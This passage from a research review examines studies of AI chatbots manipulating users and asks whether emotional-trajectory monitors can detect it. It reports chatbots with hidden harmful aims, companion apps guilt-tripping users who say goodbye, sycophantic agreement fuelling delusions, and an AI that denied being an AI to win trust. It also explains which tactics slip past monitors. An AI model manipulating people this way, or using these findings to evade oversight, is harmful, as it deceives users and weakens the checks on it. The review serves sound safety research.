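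Another language model checked the chatbots' replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and "othering" (blaming or disparaging a group of outsiders). At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbots instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from those given only a goal.

The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side ended up on the side that the cards or the chatbot favoured.

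| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, both kinds of chatbot changed more minds than the cards did, and the small difference between the chatbots could have been due to chance. On policy, manipulative cues were more than three times as common in one condition as in the other, but the gain was at most a few percentage points.

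The tactics did seem to help in health, where they raised the share from 41 to 55 per cent. They also helped in finance when the chatbot was strengthening a preference that someone already had. The health result may simply reflect a more engaging chatbot, since participants rated it as more knowledgeable when it had instructions to manipulate (3.3 out of 5, against 2.8). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health made it less engaging on that subject.

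Actions changed less than opinions. In the policy studies, 40 per cent of people who faced the manipulative tactics agreed to sign a petition for the chatbot's side, compared with 39 per cent of those whose chatbot was given only a goal and 34 per cent of those who read the cards. In the same three groups, 15, 15 and 12 per cent donated part of their bonus, and those differences could be due to chance. People in India responded differently from people in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so these averages may not describe any one group of users well.

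*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial, with 233 people, that made a similar comparison and got a similar result. Participants imagined that they wanted to buy something, such as a fitness tracker, or that they had an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. In each case they rated four options, only one of which was good for the person described. Of the three bad fitness trackers, one might not exist, one cost more than the budget, and one had a subscription that would be expensive in the long run. Participants then discussed the options with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

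One version of the chatbot tried to help. A second had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person towards a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same scoring system and a list of 11 manipulative strategies from the psychological literature. The table shows how often people moved to a harmful option, including moves from one harmful option to another.

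| Decision | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and listed strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim made a large difference, but the list of strategies made none that the trial could detect. The chatbot without the list could have come up with many of the same strategies itself, because its prompt told it to consider the participant's beliefs, emotions and personality, then choose a strategy before each reply. The trial shows that GPT-4o could influence people's decisions without being given a list of strategies. However, the decisions were imaginary, and people may be easier to persuade when they have no money at stake.

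### Charm, guilt and fear

Sabour and colleagues also recorded which strategy the chatbot used in each reply when it had the list. The most common was to attach pleasant feelings to the bad option, with lines like "Just think how happy you'll be". This accounted for 30 per cent of replies about purchases and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems. For purchases, the next most common strategies were drawing attention away from a drawback (23 per cent), presenting a drawback as a benefit (16 per cent) and charm (14 per cent). Guilt trips and urgency together made up only 5.4 per cent of replies on either subject.

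The chatbot was free to use guilt as often as charm, so its preference for charm is informative. GPT-4o's training to be agreeable may explain this preference, in which case a less agreeable model could behave differently. Software tracking the emotions in these conversations would mostly have recorded a cheerful assistant. It would have had almost no evidence of manipulation when the chatbot steered someone away from a product's price, because the problem there is what the chatbot left out.

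Participants rarely objected to the manipulative chatbots. Between 76 and 87 per cent called them helpful, compared with 87 to 98 per cent for the honest one. In the purchase scenarios, 29 per cent of those who used the chatbot with the list of strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 per cent for the chatbot with only a hidden aim. Each group had only 38 people, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, giving the chatbot the list made people more suspicious without leading to more harmful choices.

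In the policy studies with Gemini, users also noticed little of the manipulation. On average, they rated the chatbot 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness whether or not it had been instructed to manipulate them, though they rated the manipulative version slightly less balanced (3.5, against 3.7). User complaints would therefore be a weak signal of manipulation, at least within a single conversation.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people's beliefs and actions moved less towards the chatbot's side after policy conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. Othering and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, such as the news media, were associated with more change in belief.

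These correlations are only leads for further research. The researchers tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests, which makes false positives more likely. They also had to revise the results after finding an error in their data filtering. The language model that identified the cues matched human labels about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 per cent of the time on a set that the researchers had picked for difficulty.

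The direction of cause is also unclear. The studies did not randomize which conversations contained fear, and a chatbot may have turned to fear because the person was already resisting. They did randomly assign people to chatbots with instructions to manipulate or to chatbots with only a goal, which allows a rough check. If fear and guilt put people off badly, the chatbots told to manipulate should have changed fewer minds. On policy, they changed about as many, so either fear and guilt did little damage or the other tactics made up for it.

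### Detector scores and belief shift

Shen and colleagues looked more closely at whether signs of manipulation in a transcript correspond to changes in belief. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For that question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then discussed their question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

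Some chatbots had a harmful hidden aim, such as selling a product or making the person more dependent on AI. Others had a prosocial hidden aim, and those in a control group had none. Half the chatbots also had details of the participant's background, values and personality. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. Participants' ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, counting moves in either direction. A repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced an average of 15.8, so the amount of movement was not unique to GPT-4o.

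The table shows the correlation between each of GPT-4o's scores and the size of the belief shift. GPT-4o produced the scores using prompts from earlier research. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| What GPT-4o judged | Correlation with size of belief shift |
|---|---|
| How persuasive the chatbot was | 0.137 |
| Whether it used any unethical strategy | −0.023 |
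| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 0.018 |
| Average of truthfulness, authenticity and fairness | −0.021 |
| Deception | 0.007 |
| Manipulation, with a prompt written for courtroom transcripts | 0.039 |
| Manipulation, with a prompt written for film dialogue | −0.022 |

Of the scores, only the persuasiveness rating had a statistically significant relationship with belief shift, and it accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation.

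The test is slightly unfair as a measure of the detectors because it ignores the direction of the shift. Someone who moves 20 points away from the chatbot's advice counts the same as someone who moves 20 points towards it. But when Shen and colleagues took direction into account, the persuasiveness rating's correlation fell to 0.095.

The language models that predicted the shift better (0.38 to 0.46) had the person's first rating, which the detection prompts did not use. Someone who starts at 95 has almost no room to move up, so the first rating alone helps predict the direction of any change. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that rating rather than from better analysis of the conversation.

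The predictions were also much less useful than the correlations suggest. The best model, GPT-4o, missed the final rating by an average of 14.3 points. Always predicting no change would have missed by 15.7, the average shift. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse than this baseline, missing by 15.9 and 16.6. Adding personal details about the participants made little difference. These models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

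Accuracy also depended on the chatbot's aim. GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54 when the chatbot had a harmful aim and could use personal details. When the chatbot had the same kind of details but a prosocial aim, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that influence is easier to predict when the strategy is more obvious. If so, a monitor would perform worse on subtle manipulation than on crude manipulation.

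### Persuasion by weight of facts

Emotional tactics explain little of the persuasive effect, and in political conversations much of the rest seems to come from information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. For each conversation, they randomly chose one of eight persuasion strategies for the model to use.

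The basic strategy was the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Other strategies drew on the psychology of persuasion. In moral reframing, for example, the persuader presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and in deep canvassing the persuader asks about the listener's experiences without judging them. Both were less persuasive than the basic instruction. The most successful strategy, supplying facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction.

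Strategies that led the models to make more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. GPT-4o typically made more than 25 claims per conversation when it was told to use information, and fewer than 10 under the other strategies. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was strong (0.76), but the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99 because there were only eight strategies to compare.

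Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims by the models and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is a serious problem for any detector based on emotion, because a chatbot that calmly recites invented statistics is manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, but its emotional trajectory could be completely flat. Fact-checking would be much more likely to catch it.

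The same researchers also optimised directly for persuasion. They trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's belief, generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. With open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and added about one factual claim per conversation. Unlike EvoEmo and EmoDistill, this software had no list of emotions to choose from and could select any kind of reply that worked. It selected replies with more factual claims, though they may also have contained more emotion.

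In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in another way by comparing newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies were about 54 words long and took a minute and a half.

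The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 51 words, sent after about 92 seconds. Its advantage disappeared, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. That fits the idea that AI persuades by supplying more information than a person can, but it isn't conclusive, because short messages also leave less room for reassurance and emotional appeals.

AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, a task where one might expect emotion to matter more. The result doesn't show whether facts, sympathy or something else persuaded the donors.

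These results come mostly from studies of political opinions, on which people may expect to hear arguments. Someone deciding whether to trust a new friend is in a very different position. The results also don't establish that fear or guilt is ineffective in general, since moral reframing and deep canvassing aren't meant to frighten or shame people.

### A week of friendly messages

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend someone online, spend weeks building trust, and then steer the person into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of whom had been trafficked. In one division of about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding targets and winning their trust, and senior staff then took over to get the money.

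The researchers tested whether AI could do the trust-building. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had an invented life story, made small typing errors, paused before replying and denied being an AI. The human and the AI each followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

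Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46 per cent) installed the app for the AI and about four (18 per cent) for the human. They also trusted the AI more on an average of three questionnaires (p = 0.007, so a difference this large would be rare if people trusted both equally). The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust, while ratings of the two partners' reliability did not differ significantly.

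Volunteers sent the AI at least 70 per cent of their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another said that talking to it was "almost addictive". Some briefly suspected that it was a machine but accepted its excuses, such as an apology for being forgetful after it forgot one participant's name.

The experiment was small, and 10 of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful. The human partners had six hours of training and did this as part of their ordinary jobs, so practised scammers might have done better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings.

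Even so, this is the experiment in which emotion, specifically warmth, most plausibly persuaded people. A detector for fear, guilt or sudden mood changes would have found little. Checking messages one at a time is no better, and commercial moderation filters correctly flagged none of 250 simulated conversations of this kind.

Gressel and colleagues propose looking instead for patterns across the whole conversation, such as intimacy that grows unusually fast and is followed by a turn to money. This is close to combining an emotional trajectory with a request, and it suits a scam in which no single message looks wrong. But real friendships also grow warmer, and friends sometimes discuss investments. Also, if a human takes over from the AI before anyone mentions money, the company that supplies the AI may see only the friendly part.

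### Calm steering and failed pressure

In the Gemini policy studies, a monitor that flagged any conversation with at least one manipulative cue in five replies would have caught about 84 per cent of conversations with chatbots instructed to manipulate, but only 37 per cent of those with chatbots given just a hidden goal. Yet the two conditions changed the minds of 49 and 46 per cent of opposing participants, respectively. This rough calculation of the detection rates assumes that every reply in a condition was equally likely to contain a cue. Cues probably cluster in particular conversations, which would lower both detection rates.

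A monitor could therefore catch most of the conversations in one condition and miss most of those in another that was almost as effective. If appeals to fear and guilt do go with less change, the chatbot would be failing to influence the person in some of the conversations the monitor flagged with the most confidence.

Failed pressure is still worth detecting, because it can distress people even when they refuse and it reveals something about the chatbot's aim. It also happens outside laboratories. Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. But a company that measures sales has a strong incentive to drop tactics that annoy customers and keep those that nobody notices. Over time, the remaining manipulation could be the kind with the fewest emotional warning signs.

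Training a detector on simulated conversations could make this problem worse. When Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participant, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5 per cent of replies from chatbots told to manipulate and 22.3 per cent of replies from those given only a goal. Both rates were more than twice as high as with real people. This may be partly because the researchers could prompt the chatbot more aggressively when no real person would read its replies. A detector trained on such conversations would be tuned to manipulation much more blatant than it usually was with people.

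The experiments are weaker evidence against tracking the order of emotions, because none of them varied it. They compared the presence or number of tactics, so a frightening message counted the same whether or not the chatbot later withdrew the threat. In Dolinski and Nawrat's laboratory, fear made students more willing to help only once it had lifted. Fear could therefore be associated with less compliance on average but still increase it when relief and a request follow immediately. Testing this would require chatbots that gave everyone the same facts and request but expressed their emotions in different orders.

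## Observation of chatbots in use

Many of the chatbots in those experiments pressured people because researchers had told them to. Studies of commercial chatbots can show whether similar behaviour occurs without such instructions. Some of the clearest evidence comes from chatbots' replies to users who say goodbye on companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support.

### Replies to a goodbye

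In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot, and then send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
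|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 per cent. Flourish, the exception, is a wellbeing app run as a public benefit corporation and, unlike the others, sold no premium extras at the time. It shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave, but a single exception can't prove that commercial incentives explain the difference.

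About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). Others implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user left (21 per cent), pressed the user to answer a question (20 per cent), hinted at something the user would miss by leaving (16 per cent), or described restraining the user, for example by grabbing their arm (13 per cent). A few ignored the goodbye. Some replies used more than one tactic.

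The count is broad because it includes replies like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without manipulating anyone. It also doesn't measure how often real users get such replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which their creators may have written to be possessive.

### Why people stayed

De Freitas and his co-authors then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

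| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Chatbot would suffer | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The reply most effective at keeping people chatting was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Curiosity helped explain its effect. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry people wrote only a quick objection. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the increases.

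The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent answered politely. One reassured the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". Extra time in an app is therefore poor evidence that the user wanted to stay.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The tactic therefore doesn't seem to depend on a gradual build-up of warmth, so a detector that looks for one could miss it.

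In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated it. The replies about restraint and suffering made them more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. The hint had neither effect, although people rated it more manipulative than a neutral reply.

People may resist the hint better if they recognise its purpose. A later summary of the research, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity. Labelling the tactic might therefore help people leave.

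### Monitoring the moment of departure

Goodbyes suit trajectory monitoring because software can locate them. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that a goodbye is "a very clear instance when the user wants to leave". A monitor could find that moment with a list of common farewells, compare the chatbot's tone just before and after it, and count how often the user has to repeat the goodbye.

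The user has also said they want to leave, so a monitor can detect from the transcript alone that "No, you're not going" opposes that wish, without establishing why the chatbot wrote it. To judge the smoke-alarm conversation, a monitor would need the manufacturer's data sheet.

However, many users leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched three collections of real conversations for 60 farewell expressions and found them in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of some of the longest.

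An emotion classifier would also miss the most effective tactic, a reply such as "I want to say one more thing," because it expresses almost no emotion. The classifier would probably detect a chatbot that pleaded or described grabbing the user's arm. A monitor would do better to check whether the reply accepts the user's goodbye, and use emotion as supporting evidence. However, resisting a goodbye is sometimes right, for example when the user has hinted at suicide.

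### Emotion in developers' own data

Most emotional conversations have no such obvious moment to check, so developers have looked for broader changes. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations and identified 131,484 (2.9 per cent) in which people sought things like relationship advice, coaching, counselling or companionship.

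The researchers measured how emotion changed in conversations with at least six user messages, excluding role-play. A small Claude model rated the user's language on a five-point scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1), and the researchers compared the first three messages with the last three. On average, people sounded slightly more positive at the end, though the most common result was no change and large swings in either direction were uncommon. Many of the Chinese users in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* also sounded more positive after Robert replied to them.

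This improvement may partly reflect how people talk about problems. Anthropic points out that people may describe a problem at the start and then discuss it in more neutral language, whether or not they feel better.

The method would also make a poor manipulation detector. It excludes everything between the opening and closing messages, so it could miss a brief scare like those in the compliance experiments. By design, it also scores tone regardless of subject matter. The scoring instructions in Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. This rule makes sense for measuring tone, but a monitor that used it could record a dangerous conversation as an improvement.

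OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for changes over days and weeks. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), they ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier flagged a particular sign of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. A single instance flagged the whole conversation, so the results did not record the order of events within it.

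Phang and colleagues then followed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and calculated whether each sign became more or less common in their conversations. For most users the trend was flat or downward, but for a small group it rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those users' lives had caused the rise.

The two organizations also ran a four-week trial with 981 people, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants used ChatGPT every day and then reported how pleasant and how intense their emotions were, which ordinary chat logs don't record. People who spent more time using it ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial levels of loneliness and dependence. But the researchers did not assign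 how much time people spent with the chatbot, so increasing loneliness could have led people to use it more.

The researchers assigned some participants a voice chatbot with an emotionally engaging personality and others one with a more distant, professional manner. The engaging version showed more signs of emotion, but its users did not clearly express more emotion themselves, which is another reason to track both sides of a conversation.

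In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how users and chatbots respond to each other. They sorted user messages into five states, such as distress or asking for help, and chatbot replies into seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or emotional validation. From about 47,000 messages, they estimated how likely chatbots were to give each type of reply when the user was in each state. EvoEmo, by contrast, used a table of probabilities to choose a chatbot's next emotion.

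In one part of the study, 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. When they were distressed, it asked fewer follow-up questions over time. When the distress came from within rather than from outside events, it also increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere instead of challenging what they said. A monitor that analysed each conversation separately could easily miss this gradual change.

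The absence of disagreement is also hard to measure. The language model that labelled the conversations detected only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred someone elsewhere. A monitor with the same weakness would often wrongly record that a chatbot had gone along with a user.

### Agreement in harmful conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. Some users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or another revolutionary theory, and others believed the chatbot was conscious.

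More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered users or affirmed their ideas. In over a third of messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also tended to continue for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

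In the three messages after expressing romantic interest, users were less than half as likely as usual to express a delusion. A detector that used affection to predict delusional statements in the next few messages would often be wrong.

These figures also don't show that warmth or agreement rose before the harm. Sycophancy was so common that it had little room to rise, and windows of three messages are too short to reveal a build-up over weeks. The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, many of whom may get as much flattery. Most of the chats used GPT-4o, so newer models may behave differently.

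In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a much broader sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, replace their values with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, the highest rate of any topic.

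False beliefs usually came from the user rather than the chatbot. The user voiced a suspicion, such as being under surveillance, and the chatbot emphatically confirmed it. The user then made a larger claim, and the chatbot confirmed that too. Most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs escalated in this way. Conversations in which users asked the chatbot for moral verdicts or told it to make their decisions usually stayed stable.

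"Escalated" here means that the beliefs became broader or more distorted, not that the chatbot became warmer. A language model judged the escalation from summaries of groups of similar conversations, which is less precise than scoring each message. The results suggest that agreement can stay constant while the beliefs escalate. A detector might therefore work better if it tracked what the user claims and whether the chatbot ever questions it, rather than changes in tone.

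Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. The share was below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, probably because many of them had come to regret it. Positive feedback may therefore mean only that the user hasn't noticed a problem.

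### Feelings, causes and intentions

Sharma and colleagues could confirm harm only when the user wrote about it in the same conversation. Some people, for example, sent a message the chatbot had drafted, then returned to complain that "it wasn't me". Others presumably felt the same regret but never mentioned it. As with the smoke-alarm customer, researchers can't tell from a log whether a polite reply matches what the user feels.

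Logs also don't show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently or the person hadn't used it. Some of the people in delusional spirals might have developed similar beliefs anyway. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of potential harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but they couldn't tell why. The models may have changed, more vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide.

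Observations of chatbots in use also usually lack information about intent, unlike experiments that assign the chatbot a hidden aim. De Freitas and colleagues did not know whether the companion apps' developers had asked for manipulative farewells or the models had learned them in training. A monitor does not need this information when a user says goodbye, because the user has said they want to leave. Detecting manipulation without it is much harder in a delusional spiral, where the user often wants the chatbot to agree.

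Emotional tone can't show whether a chatbot's response is harmful either. In the logs of the 19 harmed users, Moore and colleagues found 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in response to about two-thirds of these messages, but discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56 per cent of cases. In about 10 per cent, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Any of these responses could have a gentle, sympathetic tone.

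A user's emotions during a conversation can be a poor guide to whether the chatbot is helping. A woman who tells a chatbot about her brother's death may write her saddest messages just after it asks the question that helps her most. If a chatbot agrees with a man that he has worked out how to travel faster than light, he may be delighted throughout the conversation.

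## How a detector of emotional trajectories would work

To follow an emotional trajectory, the software has to split the conversation into turns and score the emotion in each one. It then calculates features that describe how the scores change, and decides after every turn whether to raise a flag.

### Turning messages into scores

A turn is usually everything that one party writes before the other replies. Scoring a whole turn at once can hide a sudden emotional swing, because a chatbot can put a scare, some reassurance and a request into one long message. Scoring each sentence separately would reveal the swing, but would give the software less text to judge each time. The detector also needs to track the two speakers separately and record when each message arrived.

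A detector can score emotion by category (such as fear or joy), on scales, or both. The most common scales are pleasantness and intensity, which psychologists call valence and arousal. Categories separate anger from fear, which can score the same on both scales. Scales make it easier to measure how far someone's mood has moved.

The simplest way to get scores is to look up each word in a list. Hipson and Mohammad (2021), in *Emotion Dynamics in Movie Dialogues*, used a list of about 20,000 English words with scores for pleasantness and intensity, and averaged the scores over ten words at a time. "Nice", for example, scores 0.93 out of 1 for pleasantness. The scores don't depend on neighbouring words, so "nice" gets the same score in "not nice". A language model can take the whole sentence and the earlier turns into account, but it takes more computation.

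### Features of a trajectory

The table gives invented pleasantness scores for the smoke-alarm conversation, from −1 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant). The customer writes first in each pair of messages.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chatbot | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Software can calculate several features from these scores. In the formulas, aᵢ is the score of the chatbot's i-th message, cᵢ is the score of the customer's i-th message, ā is the average of the chatbot's scores, n is the number of chatbot messages, and m is the average message number (here 2.5).

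| Feature | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Σ(i − m)(aᵢ − ā) / Σ(i − m)² | −0.02 |
| Variability | √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / n] | 0.58 |
| Instability | Σ(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ)² / (n − 1) | 1.34 |
| Persistence | Σ(aᵢ − ā)(aᵢ₊₁ − ā) / Σ(aᵢ − ā)² | −0.63 |
| Reversals | Number of times that aᵢ × aᵢ₊₁ is below 0 | 2 |
| Distance to request | Number of the message with the request, minus number of the message that completed the last reversal | 1 |
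| Following | Correlation between aᵢ and cᵢ₊₁ | 0.92 |

The slope is almost flat because the scare and the reassurance cancel out. A detector that looked only for a steady rise or fall would miss both.

Variability measures how widely the scores are spread, regardless of their order. If the chatbot had sent the same four messages in order from most to least pleasant, variability would still be 0.58, but instability would fall from 1.34 to 0.38. Persistence is close to 1 when a mood tends to last from one message to the next, and negative when the mood tends to flip. A reversal is a change from pleasant to unpleasant or back. The software should ignore scores near zero so that trivial changes in wording don't count as reversals.

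The detector should measure the gap between the relief and the request in seconds as well as messages, because the effect of fear-then-relief fades quickly. It also needs to recognise requests, which is a separate task from scoring emotion.

The last feature measures how closely the customer's emotion follows the chatbot's. The correlation is 0.92 between the chatbot's message and the customer's reply, but −0.07 between the customer's message and the chatbot's answer. The chatbot therefore seems to lead, whereas a sympathetic chatbot would tend to follow the customer. But each figure comes from only three pairs of messages, so chance could easily produce the difference. Even a real difference would not by itself show manipulation, because patients also follow the mood of a doctor they trust.

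Several of the seven features overlap, so they aren't seven independent pieces of evidence. As *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being* points out, persistence and variability are mathematically related, and instability combines them. A steady trend also distorts variability and persistence. For *Maternal depression across childhood and offspring young adult depression and anxiety*, researchers removed any such trend before calculating them.

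Psychologists developed these measures to study moods over days or weeks. According to *Associations Between Daily EMA of Emotional Exhaustion and Monthly Burnout Symptoms*, persistence, one of the more complicated measures, has often improved predictions only slightly over the average and variability alone. Those studies used people's own reports to predict their health, so persistence could still be more useful for studying a chatbot.

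Hipson and Mohammad adapted other ideas from psychology to dialogue. They calculated each film character's "home base", the range of emotion in which the character usually speaks, then measured how often the character left it, how far they went and how quickly they returned. Across 2,687 characters, a typical departure lasted about three turns. Each character had at least 50 turns. The smoke-alarm chatbot had four, which is too few to establish a home base, but a detector could calculate one from the chatbot's conversations with other customers.

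### Deciding when to flag

The detector can decide between two explanations for the sequence of emotions by computing a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sequence is under one explanation than under the other.

Suppose a manipulative chatbot has a 0.7 probability of switching between warm and hostile at each message, while an ordinary speaker has a 0.2 probability. These numbers are invented, and the two moods greatly simplify EvoEmo's table of seven emotions. The manipulative chatbot is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, times as likely to switch at each message, so four switches in a row give a likelihood ratio of 3.5⁴, or about 150.

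Manipulation would still be unlikely after these switches if only one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative. The odds before counting the switches would be 1 to 999, and multiplying by 150 gives 150 to 999, a probability of about 13 per cent. It would take six switches in a row to push the probability above 50 per cent.

Each message without a switch lowers the ratio, multiplying it by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Four switches in five opportunities therefore give a ratio of only about 56 and a probability of about 5 per cent.

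The result also depends on who else might have produced the sequence. A firm but fair mediator might praise people when they compromise and rebuke them when they stall, switching with probability 0.5. If the alternative to a manipulator is this mediator, four switches in a row give a ratio of (0.7/0.5)⁴, or about 3.8. At the same prior odds, the probability of manipulation is then less than 0.4 per cent, and it would take 21 consecutive switches to raise it above 50 per cent.

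A detector that makes a decision after every turn has a new chance of a false alarm each time. If that chance is 1 per cent per turn, and the turns are independent, the detector will flag about 18 per cent of honest 20-turn conversations at least once.

A running likelihood ratio can control this. If the detector's model of ordinary speakers is right, the chance that an ordinary conversation ever reaches a ratio of 150 is at most 1 in 150, however long it lasts. But the guarantee fails for the mediator. A detector that models only manipulative chatbots and ordinary speakers multiplies its ratio by 3.5 for every message with a switch and by 0.375 for every message without one. On average, half of the mediator's messages contain a switch, and one message of each kind multiplies the ratio by about 1.3. The ratio therefore tends to rise, and a long enough mediation will almost certainly trigger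 a flag.

### Accuracy in scoring emotion

The example so far assumes that the software labels every emotion correctly. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) tested how well four language models label emotions in several collections of dialogue, without training them for the task. The table shows F1 scores for one of the models, Llama 70B. An F1 score combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

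| Emotion | Lines from *Friends* | Everyday dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Surprise | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Anger | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Sadness | 0.47 | 0.25 |
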